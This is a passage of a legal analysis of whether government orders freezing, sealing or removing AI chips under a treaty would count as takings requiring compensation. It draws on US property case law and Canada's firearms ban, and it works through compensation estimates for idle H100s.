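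In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), General Motors had about six years left on its lease of a Chicago warehouse for car parts. In 1942 the government took part of the building for about a year, with an option to stay longer. General Motors had to clear out its stock and tear down the bins and shelves it had built. The government offered a share of the normal long-term rent for an empty warehouse. The Supreme Court thought this unfair, because the government could then use a building cheaply through a series of short takings while the tenant paid for all the disruption. It held that compensation should be based on the price at which a long-term tenant would sublet a working warehouse for a short time. Such a tenant would charge more if it had to move everything out first, so moving costs could be evidence of that price, but General Motors could not recover them as a separate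 item. The company could also recover for fixtures the government destroyed or damaged.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) concerned compensation for lost customers. The Army took over Kimball's family-owned laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it until March 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. Kimball had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. The trial court awarded $70,000 a year in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the customers Kimball had lost.

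The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Kimball might be entitled to more. When the government takes a property permanently, it normally pays nothing for the business, on the theory that the owner can start again elsewhere. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), owners who lost land specially suited to growing corn to the Army got no payment for their ruined business. But Kimball could hardly build a second laundry for three years and then return to the first. Justice Felix Frankfurter therefore treated its delivery routes as something of value that the Army had taken along with the plant. Kimball still had to prove what a buyer would have paid for the routes, and could not claim the profits it had hoped to make.

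*Kimball* would be very useful to a cloud company. The company could not rent replacement chips during a nationwide freeze, because the other large clusters would be frozen too, and customers who moved to a foreign provider might never return. The government would answer that the Army used Kimball's plant and kept the company from serving its routes, while nobody would take over the cloud company's operations under a chip freeze. If a court has already found a temporary taking, the two cases would apply to a power-down roughly as follows.

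| Loss | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| Rent the chips would have earned from lawful work | Yes, as the main measure |
| Moving customers' files and restarting the servers | Probably, as evidence of the rental price |
| Servers damaged during the freeze | Yes, beyond ordinary wear |
| Customers who leave for good | Possibly, if the owner could not serve them another way |
| Profits from a product that launches late | No |
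| A training run that the treaty bans anyway | No |

Rent for bare chips is lower than the price of a cloud service, which also covers the building, staff and electricity. Electricity is a small part of the gap, since an H100 drawing its full 700 watts uses less than 6 cents' worth an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a rental price of $2. Staff and buildings are a larger part, but an owner who has to keep both ready for the end of the freeze would want the government to pay for them.

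The freeze would also distort the market used to set the rent. Frozen chips would have no rental value, while the few still in use might become very expensive. Courts generally try to ignore price changes caused by the government's own project. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to award the owner of a requisitioned tugboat the extra value created by the government's wartime demand for tugs. By the same logic, a court would probably use rents from before anyone expected the freeze, adjusted for the treaty's lawful limits on training.

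Any aid the owner had already received would probably reduce the award. Congress provided $46.5 billion in emergency rental assistance during the pandemic, and tenants' advocates told the Associated Press that landlords had benefited from it. Landlords said the money came slowly and never covered their losses. A chip statute could avoid a similar argument by paying owners a fixed daily rate during the freeze and deducting it from any later award. For a small studio, a modest payment within the month would be worth more than a larger one after a lawsuit. Liz Leone, a landlord with 52 apartments in Las Vegas, borrowed $60,000 to get through the eviction ban and was still repaying it in 2026.

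## What decides between the two views: seals, length and later removal

Each view is probably right about some orders. A 120-day ban on selling chips looks like ordinary regulation, while a server hall with federal guards at the door looks like government possession. Most realistic orders fall between these two. A court would look at how much control the government has taken, how long it has kept it, and whether it is holding the chips in order to acquire them. If it does acquire them, the rules for setting the price determine how much money is at stake in the choice between the two views.

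### Who holds the keys

Suppose officials want the film studio's forty graphics cards switched off for 120 days. They could rely on the studio's own lock, a government seal, a government monitor or a guard.

The studio opens the circuit breaker, padlocks it with its own lock and signs a statement that it has done so. An inspector visits occasionally to check. This is similar to the wartime gold-mine order, but on a smaller scale, and under *Central Eureka* it would almost certainly count as regulation rather than a taking.

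A numbered government seal changes less than it seems to, because anyone with cutters can break it and the studio is deterred by the same legal penalty as when it used its own padlock. But the seal is government property attached to private equipment. Under *Loretto*, the size of an occupation is irrelevant, and under *Cedar Point*, its duration is largely irrelevant too, so a judge who read these cases literally could find that the seal is a physical taking.

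The studio could win that argument and collect almost nothing, because the government would owe it only for the few square centimetres of cabinet door under the seal. To recover rent for the idle cards, the studio would have to show that the seal also took the cards behind the door. No court appears to have decided whether sealing goods in their owner's building takes the goods. Officials could avoid the claim for the door by making the studio buy and fit the seals and having inspectors record the seal numbers, since *Loretto* treated equipment belonging to the property owner differently.

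The government has fared worse in court when it has installed monitors on private land. In *Hendler v. United States* (1991), EPA had drilled wells on private land in southern California to track pollution from a nearby waste site, and its staff kept returning to take samples. The Federal Circuit held that the wells were a physical taking, although they occupied little ground and EPA could have removed them one day. The owners received no compensation, because the courts found that the clean-up had benefited the rest of their land. In *Otay Mesa Property v. United States* (2012), the government conceded that it had taken an easement by burying motion sensors on private land near the Mexican border. A federal power meter bolted to a data-centre wall with no removal date is fairly similar, and here too the owner's safest claim is for the wall space.

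Posting a guard can amount to regulating the chips or possessing them, depending on where the guard stands. A guard who checks vans at the loading dock is enforcing a transfer ban, but one who turns the owner's technicians away from the server hall has taken over the room, as the government took over Pewee's coal mine, even if no flag is raised to show it. A good practical test is whether the owner's staff can fix a burst cooling pipe. If they can go in and repair it, the owner still has possession in a meaningful sense, but if they have to wait for an official with the only key, possession seems to lie with the government.

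Regulation therefore probably becomes occupation somewhere between a seal and a guarded room, at the point where the owner needs permission to enter, maintain the machines or keep other people out. The best evidence would be the access log, the list of keyholders and any terms in the order about damage. A Federal Circuit ruling on goods sealed in place would settle most of the remaining questions. Until there is one, the government can reduce the risk that a freeze counts as occupation by leaving the keys with the owner.

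### A church camp and a lake

The U.S. Supreme Court's *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) is the owners' best authority on temporary losses. A flood destroyed the buildings at the church's camp in 1978, and the next year the county temporarily banned construction in the flood area. California's courts would not let the church claim money for the period of the ban. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that if a rule takes away all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the rule was in force, even if it later repeals the rule.

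The Court decided only what the government owes once there has been a taking, so its ruling does not establish that chip owners must be paid. It did not decide whether the ban was a taking. A California court later held that it was not, although the "temporary" ban had lasted more than six years before a permanent one replaced it. The Supreme Court had also left the county free to argue that the ban was a safety measure and so required no payment. The government would certainly make the same argument about chips.

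The U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) addressed the question *First English* left open. Construction around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the water, feeding algae that clouded the famously clear lake. The regional planning agency stopped nearly all construction on the most sensitive land for 32 months, from August 1981 to April 1984, while it wrote a plan. About 400 owners of vacant lots argued that a ban on all economic use requires compensation, however short the ban is.

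The landowners lost 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that courts must consider the property as a whole, including its duration. He reasoned that a 32-month ban takes only part of an ownership that lasts indefinitely, and that the land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition is lifted". He also warned that if governments had to pay for every pause, planners would rush their work or give up on pauses, and owners would hurry to build before the plan was ready. The main argument for a standstill order is similar, since chip owners might otherwise hurry to train models before the plan was ready.

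The ruling in *Tahoe-Sierra* is narrower than government lawyers sometimes suggest, because on appeal the owners had given up any claim under the Penn Central test and argued only for an automatic rule. Stevens acknowledged in a footnote that their land might have been taken under that test. He also thought that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but refused to set a cut-off. A chip owner who argued the individual facts would be making a different claim from the one that failed.

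Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the label "temporary" proved little. By his count, the owners had been unable to build for almost six years, because a court order blocked construction from 1984 until the agency adopted a revised plan in 1987. The ban in *Lucas*, which was treated as permanent, had lasted less than two years. He added that if the government had leased the lots for six years to keep them empty, it would have had to pay rent.

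Another part of Rehnquist's dissent might help the government. He accepted that short planning pauses are a familiar limit on owning land, and listed states that cap them. Oregon's cap was 120 days with one extension of six months, and Colorado and New Jersey allowed six months. The treaty draft's 120 days for consolidation would fit within all of these caps. But landowners have lived with such pauses for generations, and there is no similar tradition of telling companies to stop using their computers.

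Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting separately, answered the point about recovering value by quoting the economist John Maynard Keynes: "In the long run we are all dead." Thomas would have let any value left at the end reduce the compensation, but not rule out a taking.

### Six floods in a row

*Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States* (2012) shows how short interruptions can add up to a large loss. The state commission owned 23,000 acres of hardwood forest downstream from a federal dam. Each year from 1993, the Army Corps of Engineers made a separate decision to change its water releases to give farmers a longer harvest. The changes flooded the forest during the growing season and weakened the trees' roots. When a moderate drought came in 1999 and 2000, huge numbers of trees died. The trial court put the loss at more than 18 million board feet of timber and awarded $5.7 million.

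The Federal Circuit reversed because the floods were temporary. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding 8–0 that temporary flooding is not automatically exempt from the Takings Clause. It said courts should consider how long the interference lasted, whether officials intended or could foresee the damage, what the owner reasonably expected, and how severe the harm was. The Federal Circuit then upheld the award.

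An official who renews a 30-day freeze every month cannot expect a court to judge each month alone, since six separate yearly decisions were counted together in the Arkansas case. Foreseeability would also favour the owner, because an idle chip obviously earns nothing. The Corps could say that it had not intended to flood the trees, but an official who orders a freeze does intend to idle the chips.

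But the commission's claim began with water on its land. Although the Court mentioned regulation alongside physical invasion when it discussed duration, the case is weaker support for an owner whose building nobody has entered.

### Turkeys, eggs and chips

Stevens's argument depends on land lasting. A landowner who cannot build in 1983 can build much the same house in 1985. But an H100 released from a freeze is older and competes with better chips, and its owner cannot recover the lost months of computing.

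The *Tahoe-Sierra* record allows a rough comparison between a land moratorium and a chip freeze. The trial court heard that people in the area typically held a lot for 25 years before building on it. The 32-month moratorium the Court allowed took up about 11 percent of that time, and 11 percent of a five-year chip life is about 195 days. By that measure, a 120-day freeze is milder than the moratorium, while a two-year freeze, at 40 percent of the chip's life, is nearly four times as severe. No court has adopted this comparison, but it is fairer than comparing calendar days.

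The lots could also still be sold. During the two moratoria, the U.S. Forest Service bought 454 of the restricted parcels, at average prices from about $19,000 to $41,000. A chip under a transfer ban has no lawful buyer unless the government offers to buy it.

*Yancey v. United States* (1990) is one of the few cases in which a temporary ban on moving goods became a taking. The goods were perishable, and the owners kept possession throughout. The Yanceys bred turkeys in Virginia and sold the hatching eggs. The Department of Agriculture quarantined the area because of avian influenza, so they could not ship their eggs, although their own birds were healthy. They could not afford to feed a flock that earned nothing, and sold it for slaughter. The Federal Circuit upheld an award of compensation under the Penn Central test.

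By contrast, the Federal Circuit found no taking in *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009). After salmonella outbreaks, the government restricted eggs from three of the company's farms for about two years, but the company could still sell the eggs for pasteurisation at a lower price.

*Rose Acre* and *Yancey* seem to differ in whether the owner had a tolerable alternative. Rose Acre had one, as a chip owner would under a transfer ban or a workload limit. A power-down is closer to *Yancey* because it leaves the owner no other use for the chips. But after 120 days the chips still have about 93 percent of their working life left, while the Yanceys' flock was gone. A small cloud company that went bankrupt during the freeze because it couldn't make its loan payments would have a more sympathetic case.

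Evidence about depreciation matters most here. *Tahoe-Sierra* would fit chips fairly well if resale prices and rents showed that an H100 keeps most of its value for six or seven years, but losing a few months would be serious if a new generation made the chip nearly worthless within two years. A court would also have to decide whether the "property as a whole" means the chip's remaining life or its life from new. For a three-year-old chip with two years left, 120 days is 16 percent of its remaining life but only 7 percent of its full five years.

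### Holding property in order to acquire it

Governments often announce that they will acquire property long before they pay for it, and the announcement alone is not a taking. *Danforth v. United States*, a 1939 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Missouri farmland that Congress had put inside a planned floodway. The government began building a levee behind the land in 1929 and offered the owner $31,681.98 in 1932 for the right to flood it, then tried to withdraw the offer. The owner argued that the taking had happened when work began, because from then on the land could be sold only at a reduced price.

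The U.S. Supreme Court held that he was entitled to the agreed price but not to interest from those earlier dates. A fall in value caused by a coming project is a risk of ownership, and a law authorising a purchase is not itself a taking, because Congress may repeal it or fail to provide the money. In *United States v. Sponenbarger*, decided the same day, the Court rejected a claim over another planned floodway. The owner had kept possession and use of the property without interference, and the government appeared to have abandoned the project.

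*Kirby Forest Industries v. United States* (1984) updates the rule and shows its limit. The company owned about 2,200 acres of Texas timberland inside a planned nature preserve. The government filed to condemn the land in August 1978 and paid in March 1982. The Court held unanimously that the taking occurred when the government paid, chiefly because until then the company could cut its trees, develop the land or sell it. The Court added that a radical restriction on an owner's use or income may be a taking even if no official enters the property.

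A standstill order would remove the freedoms that defeated these claims. The Missouri farmer could still plough and the timber company could still log, but a chip owner under the order could neither use its chips nor sell them. *Danforth* and *Kirby Forest* therefore protect the government from claims over the treaty's announcement, and perhaps over the declaration, but much less from claims over a power-down.

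State courts have gone further when officials depress the value of property they plan to buy later. In *Klopping v. City of Whittier* (1972), the city began to condemn land for car parks, dropped the case, and announced that it would start again later. The owners said they had lost rent in the meantime. California's Supreme Court held that owners can recover such losses if the authority delays unreasonably after announcing its plans or otherwise acts unreasonably. The court did not object to ordinary planning, and a chip agency that met a published deadline would face little risk of liability under this rule.

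*Kirby v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2016), which is unrelated to the timber company, is the strongest authority for owners. A state law let the department record a map of a future road, after which owners inside the corridor generally could not build on their land or divide it. Some had waited since 1997 for a bypass around Winston-Salem. An owner could get an individual permit after a delay of up to three years, but the restrictions had no end date. The state's Supreme Court held unanimously that recording the map was a taking. It reasoned that the law benefited the public mainly by making the land cheaper to buy later, which is a purpose of eminent domain, not of the power to protect health or safety. The legislature cancelled the maps that year and later repealed the law.

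A chip freeze has a better purpose, which is to prevent prohibited training and keep chips from disappearing, and it would be useful even if the government then decided not to remove anything. But it also serves the removal, so a court might find both purposes in the same order. An internal memo about smuggling would help the government, while one about saving money on the purchase would help the owner. Either way, the North Carolina decision does not bind federal courts.

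The closest federal decision favours the government. In *Bass Enterprises Production Co. v. United States* (2004), an oil company held leases beneath land set aside for a nuclear-waste repository in New Mexico. For 45 months, officials refused to let it drill while EPA considered whether the government had to acquire the leases to keep the repository safe. EPA decided that it did not. The trial court first awarded compensation but reversed itself after *Tahoe-Sierra*, and the Federal Circuit agreed that there had been no taking. This safety freeze pending a possible purchase lasted eleven times as long as the treaty draft's 120 days. However, the oil was still in the ground when the freeze ended, and nobody had yet decided to take it. The case leaves open whether either difference matters for a standstill order followed automatically by removal.

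Two European rules limit such waits. Under Germany's building code, a town can freeze construction while it draws up a plan. The freeze normally lasts two years and can be extended in stages, but the town owes owners compensation once it has lasted more than four. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had held expropriation permits over one property for 23 years and another for eight, along with building bans, and never expropriated either. The European Court of Human Rights found no formal expropriation, since the owners could still use and sell their properties. It still found a violation, by 10 votes to 9, because the owners could neither get the time limits shortened nor claim compensation. Neither rule applies in an American court, but both suggest that a fixed end date would help the government more than careful wording about who has possession.

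### Canada's locked rifles

Canada has had something like a standstill order for guns since 2020. In May of that year the federal cabinet banned the use, sale and import of about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15, according to Global News' *Supreme Court of Canada begins to hear arguments on feds firearms ban*. Further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 brought the list to more than 2,500 models. An amnesty protects existing owners from prosecution while they arrange to dispose of their guns, so most have had to keep them locked away.

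Collection took far longer than planned. The first amnesty was due to end in April 2022, but the government did not begin paying businesses until November 2024, and individual owners could not declare their guns until 19 January 2026. By June, owners and businesses had declared, handed in or destroyed more than 142,000 guns, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). The department's April notice, *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026), gives the budget as C$248.6 million. In January, officials expected that to cover about 136,000 guns, mostly on a first-come, first-served basis, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026).

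Canada pays owners for the gun or for disabling it, but not for the years the gun spent in a safe. Owners who do not take part in the compensation program must still hand in their guns, disable them or export them at their own expense. Canada's constitution has no equivalent of the Takings Clause, so Parliament can choose how much to offer.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 19 March 2026 to hear challenges to the 2020 gun ban and held hearings on 9 and 10 November. The main issue is whether the cabinet could ban guns that some people reasonably use for hunting or sport. Two lower courts ruled that it could, in 2023 and 2025. The judges have reserved their decision, which the Government of Yukon does not expect before mid-2027 (*Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30*, 2026). The amnesty, which was to end on 30 October, now runs until 90 days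 after the ruling.

The compensation programme did not get the same extension. *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* (Dhaliwal, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet, reports that the public safety minister said in late October that the programme was nearing its end. An owner who waited for the court instead of filing a claim may therefore lose both the case and the payment. A chip statute could avoid this by letting owners accept compensation without giving up their right to sue.

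Tracey Wilson of the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, one of the challengers, complained that the government calls the guns too dangerous to keep but has "forced" owners to store them for six and a half years. She was speaking to Rebel News, in *‘We’ll hold the line’*, which openly supports her side, but her figure matches the dates. The same delay would be much worse for chips, because a rifle kept in a safe is still good after six years, while an H100 with a five-year working life would be scrap before it was collected.

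### What 1,000 idle H100s are worth

Take a company that has just bought 1,000 H100s at $31,250 each, or $31.25 million in all, and assume that they lose value evenly over five years. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a 120-day power-down costs

1,000 × $2 × 24 × 120 = $5.76 million

in lost rent. The chips also use up 120 of 1,825 days, or about 7 percent of their life, worth $2.05 million. These losses overlap, because part of the rent is there to cover the chips' ageing, so the company cannot claim both.

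Over two years the lost rent rises to $35.04 million, and the chips' loss of value from ageing rises to 40 percent, or $12.5 million. The rent exceeds the purchase price because it also has to cover the rest of the data centre and the hours when nobody rents the chips. The hourly rent is unlikely to stay at $2 for two years. If it fell in line with the chips' value, it would average $1.60 and the total would be about $28 million. For the shorter freeze, each 50-cent change in the hourly rent changes the lost rent by $1.44 million.

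If officials permanently remove the chips when the freeze ends, the company's total compensation depends on how a court classifies the freeze. The figures below exclude interest and use the constant $2 rent.

| How a court treats the freeze | Paid after 120 days | Paid after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, followed by a paid removal | $29.2 million | $18.75 million |
| The start of one acquisition, priced on the day of the freeze | $31.25 million | $31.25 million |
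| A temporary taking, followed by a paid removal | $35.0 million | $53.8 million |

After 120 days, the classification is worth $5.8 million to the company, which is enough to pay for a lawsuit but not enough to determine whether the business survives. After two years, it is worth more than the chips cost.

Under the Penn Central test, a claim for a 7 percent loss would almost certainly fail. The company might do better to compare its lost rent with the price of the chips, which gives 18 percent. But the Federal Circuit rejected a claim for a temporary loss of about that size in *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), a case about limits on leaving a federal housing programme. The 40 percent loss after two years is still below what owners have usually needed to win. But combined with a ban on every use and a plan to acquire the chips, it would give the company a case that government lawyers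 might prefer to settle.

All these sums assume that the chips keep their ordinary market price, but news that the government was about to remove them could sharply lower that price. If a buyer would pay only $10,000 a chip by day 120, compensation based on that day's price would give the company $10 million instead of $29.2 million, a bigger difference than any in the 120-day column.

Courts already have a rule for this, which they first applied against owners. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land in California to reroute a railway around a new dam's reservoir. Plans for the dam had raised local land prices, and the owners wanted the higher value. The Supreme Court held that if their land was probably within the project's scope from the start, they could not recover any increase the project caused after the government had committed itself to it. In *United States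 v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court applied the same idea in the owner's favour, so compensation must not be reduced for any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. A 1970 statute directs federal agencies to ignore both kinds of change when they buy land, but it covers only real property, so chip owners would have to rely on the court decisions.

This is consistent with *Danforth*, though the two may seem to conflict. A fall in price caused by a coming project is not in itself a taking, so an owner whose property the government never acquires gets no compensation for it. If the government does acquire the property, the valuer ignores the fall.

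The rule would not protect the company from depreciation. Chips lose value as better ones come out, whether or not they are frozen, so a valuer on day 120 would price them as 120 days older. The company would normally have earned rent to offset this loss, but under a power-down it earns none. The delay therefore costs the owner money and saves the government some. The owner in *Kirby Forest* feared the opposite, that its land would become more valuable before the government paid.

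The two sides would also dispute what counts as the project. The treaty draft bans large training runs and requires removal. If the price of H100s fell by half, government lawyers would blame most of the fall on the training ban, an ordinary regulation whose cost owners must bear. The company would reply that the ban and the removal are parts of one scheme. Prices on the day of each announcement might help separate the effects, unless the government announced both at once.

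Congress could settle most of this with one sentence setting the price as of the day of the declaration, plus interest, no matter when removal follows. In the example, this would cost $2.05 million more than paying the day-120 value. The difference would grow to $12.5 million after two years, which would give officials a reason to act quickly. The rule would not cover lost rent, but owners would know from the first day what they would be paid.

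### Likely treatment by type of order

No court has ruled on any of the orders below. Every entry is an inference from cases about land, livestock, mines and other goods, and assumes that the owner bought the chips before Congress authorised the freeze.

| Order | Likely classification | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer ban for 120 days, chips still running | Regulation | None |
| Workload limit, checked with meters the owner buys | Regulation | None |
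| Power-down for 120 days behind the owner's own lock, then release | Regulation, judged under the Penn Central test | Probably none |
| The same with government seals | Probably regulation; a claim for the sealed space is possible | None, or a nominal sum |
| Government monitor installed with no removal date | Physical taking of the space it occupies | Small; idle chips judged separately |
| Guarded room that the owner cannot enter freely | Probably a physical taking | Rental value for the period |
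| Power-down for 120 days, then permanent removal | Unsettled: regulation followed by a taking, or one taking from the first day | Value of the chips; rent for the wait is doubtful |
| Power-down renewed for two years | A serious claim under the Penn Central test | Uncertain; possibly rental value |
| Open-ended power-down awaiting removal, with no money set aside | The strongest claim of a regulatory taking | Possibly rental value from the first day |
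| Removal to a monitored site, with title and remote use kept | Unsettled | Perhaps moving costs and lost use |
| Removal to government ownership or destruction | Physical taking, unless a court accepts that the chips are dangerous property | Full market value |
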